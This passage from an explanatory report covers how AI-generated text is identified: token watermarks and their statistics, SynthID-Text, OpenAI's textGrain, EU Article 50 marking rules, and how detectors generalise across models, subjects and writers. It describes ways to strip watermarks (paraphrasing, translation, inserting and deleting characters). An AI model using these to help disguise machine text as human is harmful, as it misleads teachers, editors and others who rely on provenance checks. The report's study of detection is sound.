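| New kinds of writing, with a persona | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Later versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Later versions, new kinds of writing and a persona | 74.3% | 65.3% |

ATLAS still separated machine text from human text almost perfectly on the same later versions, so an update can make it harder to tell which company's model wrote a text even when it's still clear that a machine wrote it. The test doesn't include GPT-6.2.

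The personas alone made little difference, but telling a model to write as a patent specialist or a member of an online forum is a mild instruction. A user who told ChatGPT to imitate Claude's style might confuse the method much more. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of ways to identify models, warns that attribution from output alone is sensitive to both the prompt and the settings for choosing tokens.

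### How a watermark works

A model's maker can plant stronger evidence while the model is writing. The maker controls how the software chooses tokens, so it can leave a pattern that readers don't notice but a test can find. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple version:

1. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a seed, a number that sets the starting point of a random-number generator.
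2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green part and a red part, here taken to be equal halves. The same token and key always give the same split.
3. The software adds a bonus, $\delta$, to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the odds of each green token against each red one by $e^{\delta}$.
4. The software draws a token from the adjusted probabilities.
5. Later, someone with the key recreates the splits and counts the green tokens in the text.

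Text by a person, or by a model without this watermark, should contain about as many green tokens as red ones. If $G$ of a text's $T$ tokens are green, the z-score measures how far the count is above that expectation, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green. About 100 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so $z$ is 30/7.07, or 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss a threshold of 4, which unmarked text would exceed about three times in 100,000. A text needs at least 16 tokens to reach that threshold, and a 16-token text reaches it only if every token is green.

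A watermark is harder to detect in edited or short texts. If a person changes enough words to reduce the number of green tokens from 130 to 115, $z$ falls to 2.1 and the test doesn't detect the watermark. A passage of 50 tokens with the original 65% share of green tokens also has a $z$ of about 2.1. Rewording a text with another model, or translating it, can remove most of a watermark.

The bonus can also change what the text says. In the earlier example, a weak model completed "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 12% of the time. If "Sydney" were the only green option, a bonus of 2 would raise its probability to 50% and lower Canberra's to 45%. A better model would give "Canberra" a probability close to 100% and write it whatever its colour, so the watermark would have almost no effect there. Factual text and computer code contain many such positions,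 which makes them harder to watermark.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, changes how the software randomly picks each token but not the probabilities the model assigns. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, the software uses the key and the preceding words to assign every candidate a pseudo-random value, and the candidate with the higher value in each pair advances.

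In a single match where each value is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the two candidates are different words, the winner has the value 1 three times in four, because it has the value 0 only when both candidates do. In unmarked text, a word has the value 1 half the time. A tester with the key can therefore average the values over a whole document and check whether the result is too high for unmarked text. The values change with the context, so the tournament doesn't favour any word in the long run. If both candidates are the same word, the match adds no signal.

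According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google DeepMind tried the method on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic announced there in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. It traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

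A test for Claude's watermark can't show whether ChatGPT wrote a text, because each company has its own key. Anthropic says a positive result shows that Claude was probably involved, but can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. If Claude translates a French article into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, there may be too few changes to detect.

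### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI had a working text watermark long before it offered one to users. In a blog post about a Wall Street Journal report, Willison (2024) noted that the company had had prototypes for a couple of years. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one.

OpenAI gave its reasons for hesitating over the watermark in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the watermark highly accurate, and effective even against local changes such as paraphrasing. But users could defeat it by running the text through a translation program or another model, or by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who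 use AI for help with the language.

The same update discussed signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record attached to a file. OpenAI argued that such a signature gives no false positives. But the record is lost when someone copies the text into a new document.

OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). On October 5, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presented a text watermark as a response to European law.

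Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to add its watermark, textGrain, over the following weeks to eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming tool, for users in the European Union (EU). Software developers anywhere can switch it on for some models. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default, so the absence of a watermark is no evidence that a person wrote a text.

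With a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's test found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics. When a quarter of the words were changed, detection fell to 17%. This is hard to reconcile with the company's 2024 description of a watermark that survived paraphrasing, but OpenAI gave no figures then and may have been describing a different method.

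A false positive rate of 1% is also much too high for many uses. If textGrain's scores behave like the z-scores above, a 1% rate corresponds to a threshold of about 2.3. Raising the threshold to 4 would then cut detection to roughly 20% of the 200-token passages and half of the 400-token ones. This calculation is rough, since OpenAI's test may work differently.

Even a correct positive result doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote the text. Rijo reports that the detector indicates only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. The text could come from ChatGPT, Codex or another company's app that runs on an OpenAI model. A model trained on watermarked text can also pick up a detectable trace of the watermark, so its output could sometimes be mistaken for ChatGPT's. Still, a strong watermark is far better evidence than a similar style, because another model is very unlikely to match the secret key by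 accident.

### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted in 2026 because of the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. Features already available by then had until December 2 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Article 50*, a guide from the software company Opper, so that grace period has ended.

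The law doesn't prescribe one technique, and there is no single EU watermark, according to Silicon Canals. A company's marking has to be effective, robust and reliable only as far as technically feasible, according to Opper's guide. By Anthropic's count, about 190 organisations signed a voluntary code of practice on marking in July 2026.

Even when companies are required to mark the text their models write, not everyone can check for the mark. OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of false positives and false negatives. Its public checking tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and checks for other kinds of signal. Anthropic has promised a detection service for software developers. A teacher who suspects that a student used AI to write an essay would need access to a separate test from each company whose model the student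 might have used.

### Searching the maker's records

A company could also keep a copy of everything its models write and compare a questioned text with the copies. Krishna, Song and colleagues recommended this in a 2023 paper as "an effective defense" against paraphrasing.

An exact search would fail as soon as someone changed a word, so the software compares meanings. It turns each stored answer into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and does the same with the questioned text. A common measure of similarity between vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

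$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The software reports a match if the most similar stored answer scores above a threshold. Paraphrasing changes the words much more than the meaning, so a paraphrased text can still match.

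If a text matches an answer in the company's records, the company could also tell which model wrote that answer and when. But false matches become more likely as the records grow. If an unrelated answer has one chance in 10 billion of counting as a match, a search of a billion answers has about a 10% chance of producing at least one false match. False matches are especially likely for short factual answers, because many people would write nearly the same thing. A match can also mislead when a person asked ChatGPT to correct a draft, because the records then contain a near-copy of that person's own writing. The date of the stored answer would help only if the person could show an earlier draft.

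The method poses a serious privacy risk. Users discuss their health, relationships and employers with ChatGPT, and its answers often repeat what they wrote. The company would have to keep those answers indefinitely, including ones that users wanted to delete, or accept gaps in the record. Even a search tool that replied only "yes" or "no" could leak information. Someone who suspected a colleague of drafting a resignation letter with ChatGPT could submit a guess at the letter and see whether it matched. A watermark test avoids this problem because it needs only the text and the key.

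## Do detectors built on one model's text work on other models and later versions?

Watermarks and stored answers only help if a model's maker provides them. Otherwise, people have to use a detector trained on some models' text to check text from others. This often works when the chatbots are about the same age and are writing the same kind of text. It works much less well on unfamiliar subjects, and a detector that did well on one version of a model can fail on the next.

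### Four kinds of change

A difference between a detector's training texts and the texts it meets in use is called a distribution shift. Four of them matter here.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator | A detector trained on ChatGPT's essays meets essays by Gemini |
| Version | A detector trained on GPT-4's essays meets essays by GPT-5 |
| Topic or genre | A detector trained on ChatGPT's essays meets ChatGPT's restaurant reviews |
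| Prompt | A detector trained on essays from plain requests meets essays that ChatGPT wrote in imitation of a sample |

In practice, the generator, genre and prompts usually change together. If a university bought an essay detector in 2024 and now runs it on lab reports, the genre and the generator have both changed, and probably the prompts too. Researchers therefore built test collections such as M4, MAGE and RAID in 2023 and 2024 to cover several generators and subjects. But if a detector fails when several things change at once, the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

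### How strong a plain classifier is on familiar text

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on four collections of texts and compared it with the best detector published for each. One contains peer reviews of computer science papers. MAGE has 437,000 texts from ten sources, with machine text from 27 models. FAID contains student theses and paper abstracts, and MIRAGE contains five kinds of writing by 17 models.

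The plain classifier did about as well as the specialised detectors or better. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught essentially all of GPT-4o's peer reviews, while a detector designed for that collection caught 63.5%. It also beat that detector on reviews by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, even though its training data included neither model. On MAGE, it came within about a point of a network that reads eight times as much of each text.

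Many of the specialised detectors had looked impressive because their developers compared them with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector without retraining it. Shen and colleagues argue that this comparison cannot separate the benefit of a better design from that of better-matched training data.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

Shen and colleagues then tested each classifier on the other three collections. Each cell in the table below shows the share of machine-generated text detected at a 1% false positive rate, followed by the AUROC.

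| Trained on | Tested on peer reviews | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.9% (1.000) | 3.4% (0.533) | 34.0% (0.785) | 26.2% (0.752) |
| MAGE | 52.9% (0.931) | 80.1% (0.982) | 3.8% (0.718) | 24.2% (0.787) |
| FAID | 83.2% (0.949) | 3.5% (0.551) | 92.4% (0.997) | 37.5% (0.828) |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% (0.995) | 11.9% (0.605) | 4.2% (0.920) | 78.4% (0.976) |

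Each row shows how well one detector did across the tests, and each column is one test. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows detectors on the kind of text they were trained on. Peer reviews are fairly easy, since every detector caught at least half of the machine-written ones. MAGE is very hard for detectors trained on other data, none of which caught more than 12% of its machine-written text.

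In the table, how well detection transfers between two datasets can depend heavily on which one the detector was trained on. The MIRAGE detector caught 89.1% of machine peer reviews, but the peer review detector caught only 26.2% of MIRAGE's machine text. One likely reason is that the MIRAGE detector was trained on five kinds of writing, so it can't rely on the habits of a single genre. The MIRAGE and MAGE detectors also used a larger version of RoBERTa, so training data isn't the only difference between the rows.

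On FAID, the MIRAGE detector had a good AUROC of 0.920 but caught only 4.2% of machine text. This can happen when a few human texts get the highest scores. Suppose that 8 of 100 human texts score above every machine text and the other 92 score below every machine text. The AUROC is 0.92 because a machine text scores higher than a human text in 92% of pairs. But to flag only one of the 100 human texts, a user has to set the threshold so high that the detector catches no machine text. A developer who published only the AUROC would hide this failure.

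### A new subject can matter more than a new model

FAID has separate tests for new models and new subjects. The detector chooses among three labels (human, machine and mixed), so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| FAID test | Accuracy of plain RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| Familiar subjects, familiar models | 93.7% |
| Familiar subjects, new models (Qwen, Mistral, Gemma) | 92.7% |
| New subject (IELTS essays), familiar models | 72.7% |
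| New subject and new models | 67.7% |

Detection performance fell by one percentage point when the models changed and by 21 when the subject changed. IELTS is an English test for people who mostly speak another language, so the new subject also meant a new group of human writers. A new model changes only the machine-written text, while a new subject changes the human-written text as well.

To test the effect of subject alone, Shen and colleagues kept the same 27 generators but trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten sources and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each source. At a 1% false positive rate, the detectors caught an average of 59% of machine-written text, compared with 80% when the training data included every source. The catch rate on the unseen source ranged from 87% for arguments from the Reddit forum Change My View to 27% for BBC news.

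The detector gave 99.4% of the 10,000 test texts a probability of being machine-written of either 0.05 or less or 0.95 or more, but it classified only 69% of those texts correctly. Of the 5,000 human texts, 3,019 scored at least 0.95.

Even so, the average AUROC was 0.934, because most machine texts scored higher still. The detector ranked texts mostly correctly, but its scores were useless as probabilities. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag most of the human writers. A user with samples of human writing on the new subject could raise the threshold until the detector flagged only 1% of them, and it would then catch 59% of machine text. Ordinary training produces this overconfidence because it pushes scores on familiar examples towards 0 and 1 and includes no unfamiliar examples that should score in between.

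### Partial repairs

Adding training data helped only sometimes. When Shen and colleagues trained on several pooled collections and tested on one they had left out, the best AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.868 on MIRAGE but fell from 0.920 to 0.828 on FAID.

They had more success adapting the detector to each new subject. They first prepared it by practising quick adjustments on the nine known sources, then gave it ten human and ten machine examples from the new one. This raised the average catch rate from 59% to 62.5%. Combining the original and adapted detectors raised it to 69%. If $p_1$ is the original detector's score and $p_2$ the adapted one's, the combined score is

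$$\hat{p} = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2, \qquad w = 2\,|p_1 - 0.5|$$

Suppose the original detector gives a human text and a machine text the same score, 0.96, so that $w$ is 0.92. If the adapted detector gives them 0.10 and 0.90, the combined scores are 0.89 and 0.96, and a threshold of 0.9 separates them. Oddly, this rule gives the original detector the most weight when it is confident, even though it was so often confidently wrong. Shen and colleagues chose the rule because it worked best of those they tried, so part of the gain may be luck.

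A detector can work well on a collection it wasn't trained on. Without adaptation, the classifier trained on MAGE caught 90% of early ChatGPT's answers in HC3 at a 1% false positive rate.

### Which features of language go with failure?

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) varied prompt, model and subject one at a time. They used human-written scientific abstracts, news, Amazon reviews and answers to questions, 3,000 of each. They then used seven models from the Mistral, DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and Solar families, none of them made by OpenAI. Each model wrote a counterpart to every human text with each of six kinds of prompt, giving 504,000 machine texts.

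The simplest prompt gave only basic details such as a title and a length. Others included three human-written examples, asked the model to match the style of one example, told it to think step by step, or gave it worked instructions. With the last kind, the model criticised and revised its own text to make it sound more human.

Xia and colleagues trained a separate detector on each combination of prompt, model and subject, using two kinds of network, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Nearly all were almost perfect on familiar text. The three kinds of change then had different effects:

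- **Prompt:** Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when a detector moved to or from text written with three human examples. Other changes of prompt mattered little.
- **Model:** Detectors trained on Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama's text. Transfer between the other models was steadier.
- **Subject:** Detectors trained on abstracts were right about news articles as little as 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news.

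To explain these drops, Xia and colleagues measured 80 features, such as verb tenses, pronouns and sentence length. For each feature, they subtracted the gap between human and machine text in the test data from the gap in the training data. Suppose past-tense verbs make up 6% of people's words and 3% of the machine's in training, but 6% and 5% in the test. The gap shrinks from three percentage points to one, a shift of two points. Past tense would then be weaker evidence of human writing for a detector that had learned to use it.

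The shifts were only loosely correlated with failure. When the model changed, the shift most strongly correlated with accuracy was in past tense for DeBERTa (0.42) and in the pronoun "it" for RoBERTa (0.39). A correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. When the subject changed, passive verbs had a correlation of about 0.3, perhaps because abstracts use so many of them, but no feature remained significant in that case after Xia and colleagues corrected for testing so many.

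The relationship was much clearer in some narrower cases. When the prompt changed for reviews by Llama, the shift in the number of short sentences had a correlation above 0.7 with the detector's accuracy. No feature explains every case, perhaps because a detector learns whichever differences its training texts happen to contain, and two networks can learn different ones from the same texts.

The method may also miss features that harm transfer equally in both directions. A feature's shift from Qwen to Llama has the opposite sign to its shift from Llama to Qwen, so such a feature would show a correlation near zero.

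### What happens when ChatGPT changes version

EvoBench, a 2025 collection, was an early attempt to test detectors on successive versions of the same models. The OpenAI versions that *WaveDetect* (2026) lists from EvoBench all belong to GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so EvoBench could not show how well detectors would work on GPT-5.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) covers a much longer series. It had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018. Fourteen versions were OpenAI's, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, and the rest were Meta's and Alibaba's. Each version reduced each abstract to a list of points and then expanded the list into a new abstract. The subject and prompts stayed the same, so only the model changed.

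RoBERTa detectors tested on the same model version they were trained on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites at a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the results for other versions.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Llama 3.3 | 99.5% |
| Earlier Llama versions | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | 94.7% |
| All earlier OpenAI versions | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
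| All earlier OpenAI versions | GPT-5.1 | 85.5% |
| All earlier Meta versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| Any of the three GPT-5.6 versions | GPT-4 | 0.2% at most |

Detection held up through most model updates but collapsed at two, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer (a small open model that Meta released in August 2026). It depended more on the age of the models than on which company made them. A detector trained on GPT-4o text recognised text from a Meta model of the same month almost perfectly, while one trained on GPT-4 text missed nearly all text written by GPT-5.4.

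According to Nakajima and Mizuno, earlier work by Antoun, Sagot and Seddah had already found that detection can transfer between models, and had linked this to properties such as a model's size. But companies often keep those properties secret, so Nakajima and Mizuno compared vocabularies instead. If $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the shares of two versions' text made up of the word $w$, and $M(w)$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

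$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 when two models use the same words at the same rates and 1 when they have no words in common. If two models wrote only the words "use" and "utilize", one choosing "use" 75% of the time and the other 25%, the divergence would be 0.19.

Detection carried over less well between versions whose vocabularies differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.85 across 253 pairs. Controlling for release date, company and text length changed this only to −0.80. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabularies differed most from their closest predecessors'. These patterns don't prove that vocabulary caused the failures, but a simple detector that looks only at which words occur failed on the same two versions, catching 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and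 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The failures also occurred with two other rewriting prompts.

The break at GPT-5 also appears in student-style essays. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) had seven OpenAI models answer two questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and trained a classifier for each model on perplexity scores from GPT-2. Classifiers trained on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini each detected essays from the other four models well, with AUROCs above 0.8. GPT-5 and o4-mini formed a separate pair, whose essays those five classifiers detected poorly. The human test set had only 100 essays, and the same two questions appeared in training and testing, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Still, Hao found the same break as Nakajima and Mizuno using different features and a different kind of writing.

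### Do commercial detectors keep up?

Commercial detectors also miss much of a new model's text for a while after its release. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts by GPT-5.4, which was released on March 5, 2026. Pangram labelled only 34% of them as written or assisted by AI, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Detection improved greatly with Pangram 3.3.2 in May.

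At about the same time, Pangram itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues suggest that different text lengths, prompts and subjects might explain the gap. If so, a detector's published catch rate for a model is specific to the prompts and genres tested.

Nakajima and Mizuno later ran Pangram 3.3.2 on their abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, and flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The most recent model versions in the test were not always the hardest to detect, and GPT-5 was among the easiest. GPT-5 had been out for a year by then, so Pangram had presumably trained on its text.

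None of these tests includes GPT-6.2. The newest OpenAI versions tested are the three GPT-5.6 models, and detectors trained on earlier OpenAI versions caught more than 85% of their rewrites. A version number doesn't reliably predict whether detectors will have trouble, since they had none with Llama 4 but a great deal with GPT-5. Anyone with a few thousand samples of GPT-6.2's writing could measure how much its vocabulary differs from that of earlier versions, which would give an early warning that detectors might miss its text.

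### Ways to keep a detector up to date

Retraining a detector on each new model version works, but text from the old versions has to stay in the training data. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of versions, each pair from the same company. In 41 of them, the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites. Journals still receive text written by old models, and published papers contain a lot more of it.

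They tried three ways of covering all 23 versions:

| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own 1% threshold; flag if any one fires | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on a mixture of all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| 23 detectors with thresholds set for the group as a whole | About 1% | About one in six |

False positives add up when many detectors check the same text. If the 23 detectors had erred independently, together they would have flagged $1 - 0.99^{23}$, or about 21%, of the human abstracts. The actual figure was lower because the detectors often flagged the same abstracts. Setting the thresholds for the whole group gave the best balance, and the group still caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites across the 23 versions.

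Ren and colleagues propose a method that needs no labelled samples from the new model. It uses older texts known to be human and a batch of unlabelled texts, some written by people and some by the model. It estimates what share of the batch resembles the known human texts, then trains a classifier to separate out the rest. This works because one model's texts resemble one another, so they stand out as a group even when no single text would. In one test, an ordinary detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of sentences by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Detectors adapted with the new method generally did about as well as ones trained on labelled text from the model they were meant to detect. A journal or a large exam board could collect the batch of texts this requires, but a teacher with one suspicious essay could not.

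Human writing also changes over time. When Ren and colleagues trained an ordinary detector on scientific abstracts from 2010, it correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% of those from 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. The adapted version's rate hardly changed, from 90.2% to 89.8%. Changes in human writing will be harder to deal with than new models, because a developer can always generate more machine text but can't easily find recent writing that is certain to be human.

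Another option is to ask a capable chatbot whether a text is machine-written. Hao's description of this method as highly unreliable fits older models but not the newest ones tested. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on one another's writing and 1,000 human texts. Models from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. The eight models from 2026, which included GPT-5.5, averaged 94%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 99%.

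The 2026 models missed 13% of text written by models of their own generation, about twice the share they missed from older models, so newer text is harder to detect even for newer detectors. They were not consistently better at recognising their own writing. They wrongly flagged 3.6% of human texts on average, which is too high for many uses. The true rate could be higher if some of the newer models were trained on these texts, which came from a public collection released in 2024.

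### A shared style or shortcuts?

A detector trained on one model's text sometimes works on other models, possibly because chatbots share an "assistant" style that it can learn from any of them. When it fails, it may have learned shortcuts that only work on its own training texts, such as the typical length or topic of the machine examples.

The shared style explains why a detector trained on GPT-4o recognised Llama 3.3 and why accuracy on FAID fell so little with new generators. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024) found that GPTZero did far worse on text from models without chat training. This fits too, because those models write more like people, as an earlier section explained. But the style does change, since detectors trained on GPT-4 did not recognise GPT-5.

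Shortcuts better explain why detectors fail on new subjects. The classifier trained on peer reviews caught only 3.4% of the machine text in MAGE, and it should have caught more if machine text shared a style. MAGE is a slightly unfair test of chatbot style, though, because some of its machine text comes from models of GPT-2's era. Xia and colleagues' experiment gives cleaner evidence, because accuracy fell from abstracts to news even though the same chatbot wrote both.

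Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, tried to separate a trained detector's signal into two parts. One part was in the network before it was trained to detect AI text, and roughly tracks how predictable a text is. Detection training added the other part. On generators the detector had never seen, the predictability part had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86 and the added part only 0.55 to 0.60.

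Smirnov then compared human and machine texts that the network treated as equally predictable. The AUROC on unseen generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58, while on familiar news it stayed at 0.99. So the detector's use of predictability carried over to unseen generators, but most of what else it had learned from the familiar texts did not.

Polished, formal human writing is also predictable. To catch 90% of text from unseen generators, one of Smirnov's detectors had to flag 69% of formal student essays from a collection it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% when the essays came from a familiar source. Smirnov also examined 56 publicly available detectors and found none that was both good at detecting new generators and fair to formal writers. Attempts to remove the bias by changing the training either left it in place, moved it to another group of writers, or made the detector worse on new models.

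The trade-off that Smirnov associates with generalisation doesn't affect every detector equally. Pangram almost never flagged the formal, human-written *PNAS* abstracts, but it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. In Smirnov's test, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which correct for how predictable a passage ought to be, were no more likely to flag formal writing than informal writing. But they caught a median of only 4.3% and 2.5%, respectively, of Nakajima and Mizuno's rewritten abstracts at a 1% false positive rate.

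## What does a positive result show about a single document?

Researchers test a detector on texts of known origin and count how often it is right. A teacher with a flagged essay knows the detector's result but not whether a machine wrote the essay. To estimate how likely that is, the teacher needs the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of machine-written texts among all the texts checked.

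### How often a flag is right

Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 of ChatGPT's essays and 9 of the 900 that students wrote, so 91% of its flags are right. OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, which caught 26% of machine text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, would flag 26 of ChatGPT's essays and 81 of the students'. With that classifier, 24% of flags would be right, so a flagged essay would probably be a student's own work.

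Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{machine} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows how much the answer depends on the base rate.

| Share of essays by ChatGPT | Flags that are right: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | Flags that are right: catches 26%, wrongly flags 9% |
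|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 3% |
| 10% | 91% | 24% |
| 50% | 99% | 74% |

The rule is easier to apply with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by $t/f$, which is 90 for the better detector and 2.9 for OpenAI's. With 100 machine essays and 900 human ones, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a flag from the better detector raises them to 10 to 1.

Small changes in the false positive rate therefore have a large effect on the share of flags that are correct. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin launched its AI detector with a claimed detection rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 1%, then admitted that the false positive rate could be up to four times as high in some cases. In the school above, a rate of 4% would cut the share of correct flags from 92% to 73%.

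An unflagged essay is less likely to have been written by ChatGPT, but how much less likely depends on the detector. ChatGPT wrote 1.1% of the essays that the better detector doesn't flag and 8.3% of those that OpenAI's doesn't flag, which is only slightly below the 10% it wrote of all the school's essays.

The base rate of AI-written text has changed quickly. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero labelled virtually no essays from 2020 to 2022 as AI-written. In 2025, 56% of applicants had at least one essay that it labelled AI-written with high confidence, although the programme forbade AI. A positive result on an essay from 2021 is almost certainly a mistake, so the same score on an essay from 2025 should lead to a different conclusion.

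The chance of at least one false positive rises with the number of texts tested, as it does with the number of detectors used. Each applicant to this programme submitted five essays. At a false positive rate of 1% per essay, with independent errors, about 4.9% of honest applicants would have at least one essay flagged. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested 72 abstracts published by 2021 on three websites: GPTZero, ZeroGPT and one called DetectGPT. Of these abstracts, 44% were flagged by at least one website, but only 4% by two or more. An editor who tries one detector after another will often get a positive result even on human-written text.

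### Why an average may not fit a particular writer

A false positive rate of 1% is an average over many writers, and the rate may be much higher for some of them. Suppose that 850 of the school's 900 honest students write in a style that the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the time, and the other 50 write in a style that it wrongly flags 9.5% of the time. The average is still 1%, but if students in both groups are equally likely to use ChatGPT, a flag is right 95% of the time for the larger group and 51% of the time for the smaller one. A teacher who knows only the average would think that a flag on a student in the smaller group is 91% likely to be right.

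The kind of text can matter as much as the writer. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a simple word-counting detector on Czech news, fiction and non-fiction. It wrongly flagged 6% of essays by Czech schoolchildren and 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. Detectors can also assign very high confidence to such mistakes (see the previous section).

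### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates is from the first months of ChatGPT. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89. If ChatGPT wrote a tenth of a class's essays, and a detector caught all of those but also flagged 61% of the rest, only about 15% of the essays it flagged would be ChatGPT's.

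Liang and colleagues suspected that limited vocabulary was making the essays predictable. The 18 essays that every detector flagged did have lower perplexity than the rest. The team then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The detectors were clearly responding to vocabulary. But the edited essays were no longer written entirely by humans, so not all the flags on the simplified essays were mistakes, and the drop to 12% shows that ChatGPT's help could make a text look *less* machine-written.

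The two groups in the comparison also differed in age, country and task, as well as first language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, argues that some of the gaps between groups may come from the conditions in which people write. If tightly regulated writing looks more like machine text, people who often write for exams will be flagged more often, whatever their first language.

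Turnitin said the finding did not apply to its own detector. Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, told The Markup that the company had trained the detector on writing by multilingual students (*AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating*, 2023). Turnitin later reported a significant gap only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

Later tests give mixed results, partly because they cover different detectors:

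- **Leading commercial detectors:** Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. In Pratama's test, it flagged none of the 36 abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries. With so few abstracts, though, the true rate could be as high as 8%.
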